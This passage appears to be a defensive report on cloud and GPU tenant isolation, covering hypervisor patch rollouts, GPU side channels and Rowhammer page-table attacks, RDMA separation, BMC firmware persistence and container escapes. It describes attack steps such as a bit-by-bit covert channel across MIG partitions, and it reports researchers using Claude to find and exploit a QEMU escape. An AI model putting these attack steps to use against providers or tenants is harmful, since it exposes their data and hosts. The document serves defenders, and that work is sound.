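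KernelCare, a commercial service, had live patches for Januscape early on, though a hosting provider complained in the forum thread *KVM exploit CVE-2026-53359 Januscape, hypervisor crash with guest root potential* that AlmaLinux 9 had none yet. OVHcloud rejected live patching because it requires a kernel to allow changes to its own running code, which weakens the kernel's hardening and makes a break-in harder to detect. OVHcloud also feared making its fleet unstable. These objections are serious for a provider that can restart its hosts within days, but less so if a restart would destroy weeks of customers' work.

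**Live migration** copies a guest's memory to another host while the guest keeps running. Suppose a guest has 256 GB of memory and changes 1 GB of it per second, and the link carries 10 GB per second. The first pass takes 25.6 seconds, during which the guest changes 25.6 GB. Copying those changes takes 2.56 seconds, and the next pass takes about a quarter of a second. The hypervisor then pauses the guest, copies the small remainder and resumes the guest on the new host. If the guest changed memory faster than the link could carry it, the remainder would never shrink.

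Claranet used live migration to empty its Proxmox hosts, restarted them one at a time and reports no downtime. OVHcloud estimated that this would take months instead of days across its larger fleet, so it reserved live migration for sensitive work, including more than 4,300 virtual machines behind its database service.

**Replacing the hypervisor under paused guests** avoids the copying. Linux can already start a new kernel directly from the old one, bypassing the server's firmware, but the new kernel would normally treat all memory as free. Kexec Handover, which entered Linux in version 6.16 in 2025, passes the new kernel a record of the memory it must not overwrite. The Live Update Orchestrator, added in version 6.19 in early 2026, coordinates the state that programs preserve across the change. A monitor can then pause its guests while the host changes kernels, then reconnect to the same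 guest memory.

The orchestrator's first version preserved memory files. In early 2026, developers were still reviewing the work on passthrough devices and IOMMU state. That work matters most for GPU hosts, because a GPU must not reset or write to the wrong page while the kernel is being replaced. A host also has to be running a kernel with these features before an emergency. The new kernel inherits memory from the old one, so the method is a poor choice for a host that someone may already have broken into.

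**Scheduled shutdown** is the crudest and most dependable method, and several providers chose it for Januscape. The Dutch provider Cyso Cloud explains in *Preventive emergency maintenance on our cloud platform* that it could have spread the work out to reduce disruption, but preferred brief reboots and a quick end to the exposure.

### Why GPU machines usually have to stop

Live migration works because the hypervisor can read and copy all of the guest's state. It can't do this on its own with a passthrough GPU, whose memory holds half-finished calculations and command queues in a form that only the device and its driver can interpret. The new host also needs a matching GPU and a way to load this state into it.

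Eight GPUs with 80 GB each hold 640 GB, which the link in the example could move in 64 seconds. The guest would have to pause for at least that long, because a modern accelerator can move more than 3 TB per second in and out of its memory, far faster than the link could copy the changes. Many training jobs could tolerate this pause. The harder problem is that GPUs in a large job also exchange data directly with GPUs on other hosts, using addresses and connections that the move would break, so all of those hosts would have to stop and reconnect together.

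NVIDIA supports migration for some virtual GPUs, where its own software on the host manages the device. It also has a tool that saves a GPU program's state into main memory, but the tool runs inside the guest, so a provider can't rely on it without the customer's cooperation.

The large clouds' documentation reflects these limits. As of 2025, Google Cloud told customers that virtual machines with GPUs could not migrate live and had to stop for host maintenance, typically with 60 minutes' notice. For some of its large AI machines, it let customers choose when to start pending maintenance. Microsoft excluded Azure's GPU line, the N series, from live migration and from updates that pause a machine while preserving its memory. AWS schedules reboots, stops and retirements for its machines and lets customers postpone many of them. It also says it can update its Nitro hypervisor in place, which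 would spare GPU customers many of those events.

### A rollout across 1,000 GPU hosts

For example, a provider with 1,000 GPU hosts in use and 20 patched spares can patch the hosts 20 at a time. In each batch, customers' jobs on 20 hosts stop and restart on the spares. Technicians then patch, restart and test the freed hosts, which become the spares for the next batch. If a batch takes three hours, the provider needs 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 batches, which take 50 × 3 = 150 hours, or a little over six days.

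The table varies the number of spares. It assumes eight GPUs per host and $2 in lost rent for each idle GPU-hour.

| Spare hosts | Batches | Hours | Rent lost per year if the spares sit idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 600 | $0.7 million |
| 10 | 100 | 300 | $1.4 million |
| 20 | 50 | 150 | $2.8 million |
| 50 | 20 | 60 | $7.0 million |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | $14.0 million |

Providers can recover some of this by renting out the spares cheaply, on terms that let them take the machines back at short notice. They can also reduce the time each batch takes. At one hour per batch, 20 spares would finish the job in 50 hours, about as fast as 60 spares at three hours per batch.

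Hardware failures, however, would lengthen the rollout. At OVHcloud's first-night rate, three to five of the 1,000 hosts would not come back by themselves. If four stayed out of service and the spares gradually fell from 20 to 16, averaging 18, the rollout would take 56 batches and 168 hours. This estimate may be optimistic because GPU servers have more parts that can fail.

Stopping one host usually stops a whole training job, and the table leaves out the GPU time this loses. For example, a model with one trillion parameters might train on 64 of these hosts, or 512 GPUs. A checkpoint, the saved state from which training can resume, needs roughly 14 bytes per parameter with a common training method, or 14 TB in total. Saving it at an assumed 50 GB per second takes about five minutes. If restarting takes another 20, each planned interruption stops training on 512 GPUs for 25 minutes, a loss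 of 213 GPU-hours.

The total then depends on scheduling. If the provider groups the job's hosts into four batches, the job loses 853 GPU-hours. If it scatters them across all 50 batches, the job stops 50 times and loses about 10,700. If it stops all 64 hosts at once for three hours, with no spares, the job loses about 1,750, still far less than with scattered hosts.

An ordinary service needs the reverse. OVHcloud tried never to restart two hosts with machines from the same customer project in the same window, so that a service with several copies would stay up. That rule suits a model endpoint with replicas on different hosts, because the operator can send requests to the remaining copies. For a training job, it would be close to the worst case. A provider has to know which kind of work it is interrupting, and often only the customer can tell it.

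The order in which a provider patches its hosts also matters. OVHcloud began with its low-cost virtual servers, because hundreds of customers share each host and someone was likely to try the published attack. By the same reasoning, a GPU host occupied entirely by one tenant can wait longer for a guest-to-host fix, perhaps until the next planned checkpoint. It shouldn't wait indefinitely, because an escape would still expose any credentials the provider keeps on the host.

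### PwnEscape's October

PwnEscape, the flaw in the host's network code, was disclosed in a less orderly way than Januscape. Before there was a public fix or identifier, Vercel's chief executive and Yibelo announced that a KVM escape existed. Cybernews suggested at the time that the lack of detail probably limited the immediate risk, but the announcement led the Perplexity engineer to rediscover the flaw.

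Kernel developers accepted the fix on 8 October and merged it into mainline Linux on 14 October. AWS published its bulletin on 15 October, telling customers of its unaffected services that they didn't need to do anything. Operators who run KVM on their own hosts had to install a new kernel and restart. By the end of the month, the fix had been public for more than three weeks. iTnews reports that by then Amazon Linux, Debian and Proxmox had shipped fixed packages and Red Hat had covered some products, while SUSE and Ubuntu were still working on theirs.

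Hosting companies responded differently. Netcup began restarting its hosts, according to Clubic, while Hetzner installed a temporary filter using eBPF, a feature that runs small, checked programs inside a live kernel. Such a filter can be installed within hours without interrupting anyone, which makes it attractive for GPU hosts. However, it blocks only the patterns its author anticipated and leaves the faulty code in place.

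The permanent fix, which stops the kernel from writing a checksum into a packet's header, may not be the last. Gerke reports that its developer, Michael Tsirkin, calls it an additional safeguard and that a fuller check of guests' packet notes is to follow, so operators who restarted in October may have to restart again.

In 2014, developers of Xen, the hypervisor that AWS then used, found a flaw that let a guest read memory belonging to the hypervisor or other guests. The Xen project shared the fix, XSA-108, privately with a list of large providers before publishing it on 1 October. AWS restarted just under 10% of its EC2 fleet in the days before publication, and Rackspace and IBM's SoftLayer also restarted machines. Outsiders could tell from the restarts that something was wrong, but not where the flaw was. For the next serious set of Xen flaws, early in 2015, AWS said it could update all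 but about 0.1% of its machines without a reboot.

Xen's approach protected customers of the listed providers better than Januscape's embargo protected OVHcloud's customers, because the largest fleets had restarted before outsiders could study the fix. Smaller providers that were not on the list did not get this extra time to patch. Xen's approach would also be hard to repeat for Linux, because thousands of companies run the same code and fixes normally go through public development.

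### Does AI leave defenders less time?

The PwnEscape team spent under $700 on model use, not counting skilled labour. According to Clubic, people directed the search, tested its hypotheses and confirmed the results. Even so, the search reportedly took only three days, while agreeing on a fix with the kernel's maintainers took several weeks.

Other accounts support a more modest version of the claim. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), a researcher describes using AI to find a flaw in the kernel's packet scheduler, write a first demonstration and make the attack more reliable. He found that AI sped up his work but was weak at reasoning and had clear blind spots, and he still needed his own judgement for the fine-tuning. The attack gained privileges within a machine but didn't escape it.

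Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes a more relevant case, in which researchers asked Anthropic's Claude to look for ways to escape from UTM, a program that runs virtual machines on Macs using QEMU. After a few more prompts, Claude had found an escape through QEMU's emulated graphics device and written about 1,500 lines of code to exploit it. In one of their first prompts, the researchers asked for flaws that developers had already fixed but that UTM's version still contained. OtterSec's researcher had looked for such flaws himself by watching code changes.

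Easier searches of this kind threaten a slow rollout more than new discoveries do. A provider that needs 150 hours to patch its hosts can finish first if working out an attack from a public fix takes two weeks. But if working out the attack takes two days, more than two thirds of the hosts in the example are still unpatched when it is ready, even if the provider starts on the day the fix appears. Attackers have used such gaps. In May 2026, Pulsed Media's *18 nodes compromised 370 customers affected Copy Fail or Dirty Frag* (2026) reported that attackers had broken in through a Linux kernel flaw while the company was still rolling out patched kernels.

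Defenders have the same tools, and they can also search their own configurations, which outsiders can't see, and repair what they find before announcing it. Yibelo was working for a bounty, and his discovery led to a fix. AI can also help with backports and tests, the stages where the distributions lagged. The number of old flaws is finite, so a few years of intensive searching could make the kernel much safer.

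Providers will have to restart hosts often. Levrard already expects OVHcloud to have to repeat its emergency procedure, and the security director whom SC Media quoted on Januscape expects automated analysis to find more bugs that are 10 or 15 years old within 12 to 18 months. If one such bug required a new host kernel every month, the provider with 20 spare hosts would have a rollout under way for 150 of every 720 hours, about a fifth of the time. More spare hosts, live patching or a working way to change the kernel beneath a paused GPU guest would reduce those hours, but better bug-finding would not.

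## Separating tenants on GPUs and the cluster network

A hypervisor controls which guest may use a GPU, but it doesn't control the work inside the chip. A GPU has its own processors, caches, memory and page tables, which its driver and firmware manage. When two customers share a GPU, their separation depends on these parts. Servers in a cluster also read and write one another's memory over networks that bypass the operating system, so tenants on different machines must be separated on the network too.

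### Five ways to share a GPU

With passthrough, one virtual machine has the whole GPU and runs the driver itself. Another tenant can use the GPU only after the first has released it.

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software (vGPU) divides one GPU among several virtual machines, or guests. Each guest has its own driver and a fixed amount of GPU memory, while a manager on the host handles the guests' access to the GPU. The guests usually take turns on the GPU's processors, though some vGPU configurations give each guest a separate hardware partition.

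Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets an operator split an H100 with 80 GB of memory into as many as seven partitions, with about 10 GB each. Each partition has its own processors, its own part of the main cache and its own path to memory.

The two lightest methods share a GPU between ordinary programs, often in containers. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time, and time-slicing runs them in turn. Each program has separate page tables, but one driver manages all the tables.

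| Mode | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants share | What to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | The whole GPU, and the driver in the guest | The server around the GPU | All GPU memory between tenants, with a full device reset |
| vGPU, taking turns | A driver, page tables and a fixed amount of memory | Processors, caches, the memory bus and the manager on the host | Registers and local memory at every turn; GPU memory when the guest ends |
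| MIG | Processors, part of the cache, and memory with its own path | Some address-translation hardware and the link to the host; also the driver, if tenants are containers | The partition's memory and caches between tenants |
| Concurrent processes (MPS) | Page tables | Nearly everything else, at the same moment | Memory and local memory as each program releases them |
| Time-slicing | Page tables | Nearly everything else, in turn | Registers and local memory at every turn; GPU memory when a program ends |

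The largest models rarely share a GPU with other tenants' workloads, because a model that needs 13 accelerators uses all of their capacity. Sharing matters more for small models, such as a customer's fine-tuned variant or the filter that checks prompts before they reach the main model. The weights of these small models may be worth less, but the filter still handles every prompt.

### LeftoverLocals and uncleared memory

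In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast scratchpad beside each group of processors, when one program finished and another began. An attacker's program could reserve local memory and read what the previous program had left there.

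On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, each such read recovered about 5.5 MB, which is all of the card's local memory (84 groups of processors with 65,536 bytes each). Over one query to a language model with seven billion parameters, the reads added up to about 181 MB. The researchers used this data to reconstruct the model's answer as it was being written. They captured the inputs to the model's last layer, then ran that layer themselves to get the words. They could run it because the model was public, so an attacker would have more trouble with a model whose weights are secret.

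NVIDIA, Intel and Arm GPUs did not show the leak. Apple had fixed its newest chips by the time of the disclosure, but some older devices remained exposed. Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD, the only one of the four affected vendors with a large data-centre business, announced a mode, off by default, that clears local memory between programs and stops them from running in parallel. An operator that shares AMD GPUs between customers should therefore check the setting.

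### Counters that MIG does not divide

MIG is supposed to prevent this kind of contact by giving each tenant separate hardware. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found that MIG leaves a part of the hardware shared on NVIDIA's GH200 (Grace Hopper), a module that combines an Arm processor and a GPU.

The GH200's GPU can work directly on data in the processor's memory. If it reads a page there often enough, the driver moves the page into the GPU's own, faster memory. The chip has 256 counters to track these reads, and by default a count of 256 triggers a move. All MIG partitions use the same counters. Two programs in different partitions can therefore send each other a message, one bit at a time:

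1. The receiver reads one of its own pages until the count is just short of the threshold.
2. To send a 1, the sender reads enough of its own pages to take over the receiver's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. The receiver makes the last few reads. If the page moves, the bit is 0. If it stays, the receiver's count was lost and the bit is 1.

This covert channel carried about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of them wrong. At that speed, a 32-byte key takes 0.03 seconds to send and a terabyte of weights about 30 years. Using more counters raised the rate to 15,500 bits per second, with about 5% errors. A covert channel requires something inside the victim's partition to send the data, such as a malicious software package. It is most useful to an attacker when the victim has blocked all the ordinary ways to send data out, as an operator might do for a sandbox.

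The researchers also spied on neighbours without an accomplice. Containers on a GH200 share one driver, so when a neighbour calls the driver, the spy's memory pages take longer to move. The spy could use these delays to tell which of 20 language models the neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy. Accuracy was 72% when the attack was trained on machines at one cloud provider and tested at another, compared with 5% for guessing. The spy could also estimate the total number of tokens in a model's prompt and answer, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

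The token estimate comes from a test of only 20 prompts, run one at a time on one small model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, and the spy already knew which model it was. The method also relied on a burst of driver activity when the model's program shut down after answering. A production server keeps running after answering and mixes many users' requests, so a spy there would need some other signal.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers it did not consider them a security issue. It argued that the leak is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that their attacks don't need a shared NVLink connection, because the contention is in the counters and the driver. NVIDIA has a point about coarseness, since nobody recovered any text. But its reply is weak on the covert channel, because a customer who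 uses MIG to isolate untrusted code would reasonably consider 8,500 bits per second a failure of that isolation.

The test separated tenants with containers, the strongest option on this chip because NVIDIA does not offer vGPU on Arm processors. vGPU would give each tenant its own driver, which might remove the delays or only move them to the vGPU manager on the host, but nobody has tested which. Tenants would still share the hardware counters, so the researchers propose giving each partition its own group of counters.

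The counters also keep their values after a program exits. The driver resets them only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU, so on a busy shared GPU the values may carry over from one tenant to the next. Earlier work found that MIG partitions share a cache of address translations and that some information leaks between their separate data caches.

### Flipped bits in GPU page tables

The attacks described so far only observe a neighbouring tenant, but in *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) took over the GPU's memory by changing the page tables that keep programs' memory separate.

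They used Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips that researchers have known about for more than a decade. The chips store bits as electrical charge in rows of cells. If a program repeatedly opens one row, charge leaks from the rows beside it, and a bit there may flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1, even if the program never accesses those rows.

A flipped bit in a page table sends the GPU to a different page. Suppose an entry in the attacker's table leads to page 900. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes this to page 964. If the attacker has arranged for page 964 to hold another part of the same page table, the attacker's program can edit that part as ordinary data. It can then map its own addresses to any page in GPU memory, including other programs' pages.

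Most of the work was getting page tables into the right places, because the driver normally stores them away from users' data. The researchers filled the GPU's memory until the driver had to put new page tables among ordinary pages, then freed the spot where they wanted a table to go. They could tell when the driver had allocated a table because the allocation took longer.

The researchers ran the attack with error correction off on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory that some clouds rent out. About 21 hours of preparation on six memory banks produced 34 bit flips, nine of them usable. After that, an ordinary program needed 17 seconds on average to gain control of all GPU memory. They then extracted a language model's weights and another program's secret keys. They also changed a single instruction in a mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of the models using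 it from as much as 80% to zero.

The researchers then took over the host while the IOMMU was switched on. The IOMMU restricted the GPU to the parts of host memory that the driver had opened to it. But the driver reads messages from the GPU in that memory, and it used some of the values without checking them. The researchers wrote false values there, which made the driver overwrite other data in the host's kernel and gave them root access. The driver needs to treat all input from the GPU as hostile, much as a hypervisor has to treat input from its guests.

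GPU driver flaws matter most for containers, which use a driver in the host's kernel. With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest, so the same flaws would only give a tenant root access to a virtual machine where the tenant is already root. The IOMMU would still keep the GPU out of other guests' memory. Unrelated tenants who must share a server are therefore much safer if each has a virtual machine and a whole GPU.

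There is less evidence about other arrangements. The attack needs unified memory, a feature that moves pages automatically between the GPU and the host. NVIDIA disables this feature when several virtual GPUs take turns on one device, which blocks this version of the attack. Lin and colleagues list the attack's effectiveness under MIG and confidential computing as unknown.

### What error correction stops

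To counter these attacks, NVIDIA mainly recommended turning on error-correcting memory (ECC). On GDDR6 cards, ECC uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow work by up to 10%, so some cloud providers leave it off. ECC blocked GPUBreach as it was first run, but a later attack from the same University of Toronto laboratory got past it.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) hammered the memory rows beside the target much harder than the decoy rows that distract the chip's built-in defence. With ECC off, this produced up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, and the whole attack took about a minute on each of the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

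So many flips sometimes land close together, and ECC can handle only a few. On these cards it adds one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, with results that depend on how many of those bits have flipped:

- After one flip, the hardware repairs the bit and the program continues.
- After two, the hardware detects an error that it can't repair, and the driver shuts down all work on the GPU. This took about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program could still use the corrupted page table.
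- After three, the pattern can look like a single error somewhere else. The hardware then "repairs" a fourth bit, reports success and carries on with bad data.

The researchers' own A6000 was the only card they could test with ECC on, because the cloud provider that rented them the others did not let customers enable it. In four memory banks they found 94 double errors, of which 26 were usable, and one usable triple error. The double errors gave root access to the host when the IOMMU was off, and the triple error did so even with it on. Preparation took about four days. The machine had a single tenant, so the test showed a program taking over its own host, not one customer attacking another.

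ECC thus lengthened the attack from about a minute to several days, and the longer attack leaves many corrected errors in the logs, where an operator can look for them. But ECC also let the attacker crash the GPU after about an hour of hammering. A cloud server takes roughly 0.3 hours to recover, so repeated crashes would keep the server out of service nearly a quarter of the time.

NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, and the researchers plan to publish their code on 15 November. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. OSG (2026), a US consortium for shared research computing, summarises the new advice as combining ECC with the IOMMU, watching for memory errors, reviewing how tenants share GPUs, and using data-centre products where security matters more.

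The data-centre GPUs that run most large models use a different kind of memory, stacked chips called HBM. The same laboratory's *GPUHammer* (2025) found no bit flips on an A100, which has HBM2e, and GPUThor caused none on an A30, which has HBM2. GPUThor also failed on three data-centre cards without HBM, the A10, L4 and L40. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the GPUThor tests on these cards covered only 1 GB of memory each and used patterns designed for different chips. Other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 on a laboratory test board, so HBM isn't immune.

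Neither study tested an H100 or any newer GPU with HBM. HBM3 adds error correction inside the memory chip. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* says this protection is on automatically in the Hopper and Blackwell cards that support it. But Lin and colleagues point out that Rowhammer has already defeated similar protection in DDR5, the main memory of ordinary servers. An operator that rents A6000 cards to strangers should act against Rowhammer, while one that runs H100s can reasonably put other risks first for now.

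### The network between servers

Training a large model, or serving one that doesn't fit on a single server, requires many servers to exchange data constantly. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) speeds this up by letting a network card read or write another server's memory without involving either operating system. The card can also reach GPU memory directly. At 400 gigabits per second, it could copy 80 GB of GPU memory in 1.6 seconds. A firewall in the host's kernel cannot block RDMA traffic, because it never passes through the kernel.

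RDMA has its own permissions. When a program registers a region of its memory, the network card issues a 32-bit key that anyone else needs to read that region. *ReDMArk*, a 2021 paper from ETH Zurich, reported that several cards issued keys in predictable patterns. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on these keys to separate tenants, and has to stop one tenant's packets from reaching another tenant's card.

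InfiniBand, a network widely used in AI clusters, separates tenants with partition keys. A central program called the subnet manager gives each port a list of the partitions it belongs to. Every packet has a partition key, and the receiving card drops any packet whose key does not match the port's list. The key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify the partition and one marks the port as a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other. If a storage server is a full member of a partition and tenants A and B are limited members, both tenants can reach their files on the server but cannot reach each other.

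A partition key is a label that is neither secret nor used for encryption. A bare-metal tenant who alters the network card's firmware might send packets with another tenant's label. The operator can have the switches check labels too, since tenants can't access the switches. The operator also needs to set the separate management key that prevents tenants from changing ports' settings. Encrypted links between GPUs, which come with confidential computing, would protect the data even if the labels failed.

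Containers make it harder to separate tenants on the network because several tenants may share one network card. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer that uses Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Slingshot network. Slingshot labels its traffic, and the sending card, the switch and the receiving card all enforce the labels. But the ordinary network rules for containers don't apply to RDMA, and without changes all containers on a server would have the same access to the card.

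Slingshot could already tie a label to a user's identity, but a container's user may be able to change that identity from inside the container. Watson and colleagues adopted a modified driver that ties the label to the container's network namespace, its private view of the network. The host creates the namespace, and the container cannot change the namespace's number. This protection fails if the host's kernel is compromised.

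NVLink connects GPUs more closely than RDMA does, letting one GPU use another's memory almost as an extension of its own. In a server with eight GPUs, the provider can program the NVLink switches to divide the GPUs into groups of one, two or four, so that each GPU reaches only the others in its group. The provider has to keep control of these switches, because a tenant who could change the groups could directly reach another tenant's GPU memory.

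In NVIDIA's newer rack-scale systems, NVLink joins 72 GPUs across 18 servers. Giving each tenant whole servers is no longer enough to isolate tenants in these systems, because those sharing a rack also need separate NVLink partitions. Even partitions don't necessarily hide activity. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite researchers who used congestion on NVLink connections to infer how GPUs were communicating.

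On bare metal, the tenant controls the operating system and can override any network policy set there. Providers can instead put a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processors and operating system, between the server and the network. Amazon's Nitro cards work in a similar way. The provider configures the DPU over a separate connection and locks out the server it is plugged into, so even a tenant with full control of the server can't change which addresses it may reach. However, the DPU is an attractive target because it handles all of the server's traffic.

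### Firmware that stays behind

A DPU is one of many devices in a server that run their own firmware. An eight-GPU machine can easily have 30 such devices, including GPUs, network cards and drives. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't replace this firmware, so if a bare-metal tenant used their full control of the machine to modify it, the changes would remain.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most sensitive component. It is a small computer on the server's main board that lets the provider switch the machine on, watch its screen and reinstall its software remotely. It runs even when the server is off. An attacker who rents a server, plants code in the BMC and returns the machine could use that code to take control of the next customer's system.

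In 2019 the security company Eclypsium tested whether changes to the firmware of a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) would persist between customers on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the server. When they rented the same machine again, the account was gone but the altered firmware was still there. Eclypsium called the problem Cloudborne. IBM rated it as low severity, which Eclypsium disputed. But IBM began reinstalling factory firmware on every BMC before giving a server to a new customer, even when the BMC already reported the latest version.

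IBM was right to ignore the reported version, because altered firmware can report a false one. BMC software also has ordinary flaws. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them bypass the login in AMI's MegaRAC, which many server makers use. A tenant may be able to reach such a flaw from inside the server.

NVIDIA recommends two further checks for every processor that runs an operating system, including BMCs and DPUs. Secure boot starts only software with a valid signature. Measured boot guards against a stolen signing key. At each stage of startup, it records a hash, a short fingerprint of the software, in a separate security chip. The provider's attestation service then requests these hashes from the chip and compares them with known good values. Each request includes a new random number so that an attacker can't replay an old response.

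These checks detect a planted BMC or DPU image if the measurement begins in hardware the tenant couldn't change. They don't automatically cover the drives and simpler cards, which have firmware but no operating system. For those, the provider has to reinstall the firmware or rely on each device to reject unsigned updates. A customer who rents bare metal for valuable weights could ask which devices the provider resets.

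### The price of one tenant per server

NVIDIA's advice to keep each server to one tenant would remove the neighbours from PAGE404 and leave GPUBreach with only the tenant's own data to steal. NVIDIA adds that it lets the server's GPUs work together more efficiently. The cost depends almost entirely on how many GPUs a customer needs. With servers of eight:

| GPUs needed | Servers | Idle GPUs | Extra cost |
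|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 700% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 167% |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | None |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 13 | 4 | 4% |

At the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for lost rent, a customer who needs one GPU but rents a whole eight-GPU server pays about $123,000 a year for the seven idle ones. A customer who needs 100 GPUs rents 104 and leaves only four idle. NVIDIA loses no money by giving its advice, since it also sells the idle GPUs, but the advice is sound for large customers and adds little to their costs.

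Cleaning a server between tenants adds proportionally more to the cost of short rentals. If wiping and checking it takes an hour, the provider loses $16 of rent each time, which is about 0.1% of a month's rent but doubles the cost of a one-hour job. Providers that sell GPU time by the minute therefore have a strong incentive to share servers or clean them less thoroughly.

For a customer who needs one GPU, renting a virtual machine with a whole GPU on a shared server is a reasonable compromise. Customers share the server, but none shares a GPU's memory, counters or driver with another customer. The hypervisor flaws described earlier still apply. Providers can also buy servers with one or two GPUs, which makes a dedicated machine affordable for models small enough to fit.

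MIG partitions and time-slicing make more sense inside one organisation, where a leaked model name or token count does little harm. When strangers share a GPU, the saving has to justify the risk. At the same rate, seven customers sharing one H100 each pay about 29 cents an hour, and moving one of them to a whole GPU costs an extra $1.71 an hour, or about $15,000 a year. That is a lot for a hobby project, but a hospital that sends patients' records through a small model should probably pay it.

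## Containers and shared model servers

Linux uses several features to keep containers apart. Namespaces give each container its own list of files, processes, users and network connections, and control groups cap the memory and processor time it can use. The kernel also splits the administrator's powers into separate capabilities, which an operator can withhold individually. A filter called seccomp blocks certain kinds of requests to the kernel.

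A container image is the package from which a container starts. It holds programs and libraries but no kernel, as Broadcom's *Impact of CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) on Container Images and Bitnami Secure Images* explains. The containers on a machine share one kernel, which accepts more than 300 kinds of request from them.

Many operators manage containers with Kubernetes, which assigns them to machines called nodes. It starts them in pods, groups of one or more containers that share a network address.

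### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

When a program reads a file, the kernel keeps a copy in memory, in the page cache, to speed up later reads. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let any ordinary user change that copy. The kernel's encryption code used part of a buffer as scratch space, and an attacker could make the code use a file's cached copy as that space. Xint, the security company that found the flaw, reports in *Copy Fail* that an attacker could write four chosen bytes into the cached copy of any readable file. The attack did not depend on lucky timing, and it worked on essentially every mainstream Linux distribution with a kernel built between 2017 and the fix in 2026.

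In *Copy Fail*, Im (2026) explains how the change passes from one container to another. Container images consist of layers, and a node normally stores identical layers only once. Suppose tenants A and B both built their images on the standard Python layer. If A's program writes to a Python library in the usual way, the kernel first makes a private copy for A. The Copy Fail flaw bypassed this step and changed the shared cached copy, so B's program could load the altered library. Im also used the flaw to get from a container to a root shell on a node in Amazon's Kubernetes service.

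An attacker must already be able to run code on the node, but any user account is enough. The node's kernel must be unpatched and must offer its encryption interface to ordinary programs, as most distributions do by default. To tamper with a particular tenant, the attacker must also share an image layer with that tenant and run on the same node. Permission to create pods can allow both, because whoever creates a pod chooses its image and can often request a node. Operators of shared clusters commonly grant this permission, for example to automated build jobs.

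The altered bytes never reach the disk, so scans of images and disk snapshots don't detect them. Im lists tools such as Tripwire, which compare files with known fingerprints, as ineffective, but Xint expects them to detect the change because they normally read files through the cache that holds the altered bytes. Xint is probably right about a tool running on the node, provided that it checks the file before the kernel drops the altered page.

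Dirty Frag is a pair of flaws in the kernel's networking code that also let an ordinary user become root on the host. CVE-2026-43284 is in the code for IPsec, a standard for encrypted traffic, and CVE-2026-43500 in the code for RxRPC, a protocol that some networked file systems use. Whether an attacker can exploit them depends more on the node's settings. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* explain that the IPsec flaw requires permission to reconfigure a network, which a program can get by creating its own namespace. Google's default seccomp filter blocks programs from creating one, but it doesn't help if a customer grants the permission directly. The RxRPC flaw affected Google's Ubuntu nodes but not nodes running Google's own operating system, which omits the RxRPC code. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) lists seven affected kernel versions, from 4.14 to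 6.18.

Xint held back its attack code for a month while distributions prepared patches. Kim reported Dirty Frag privately on 30 April, but an unrelated party published an attack on 7 May, before there was a patch, according to The Record, a security news site. Google published fixes for its own node system four days after its Copy Fail bulletin, but took 44 days after its first Dirty Frag bulletin. Its Ubuntu nodes had no fix for Fragnesia, a related flaw, for 63 days.

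Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) reported a working Copy Fail exploit in the wild on 1 May. Pulsed Media attributed its May break-in, which affected 370 customers on 18 nodes, to Copy Fail or Dirty Frag. The AI cloud Nebius had protected its latest managed images by the time it published Nebius' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2026-31431*, but customers with existing machines had to secure those machines themselves.

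None of these flaws crosses a hypervisor, so a tenant in a separate virtual machine can't use them alone to reach anyone else. Google advises customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". It recommends GKE Sandbox, which uses a program called gVisor. gVisor handles most of a container's kernel requests itself, and it blocked all three flaws.

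### The privileged step in starting a GPU container

To use a GPU, a container needs device files and driver libraries from the host, which only privileged code on the host can provide. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides them using hooks, small programs that run at fixed points while the host prepares a container. The hooks run as root, even though a stranger may have built the image they work on.

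CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) describes CVE-2024-0132, the first of two serious flaws in this step. The toolkit checked something in the image before using it, and a crafted image could change it between the check and the use. That change gave the container access to the host's files and, through them, control of the host.

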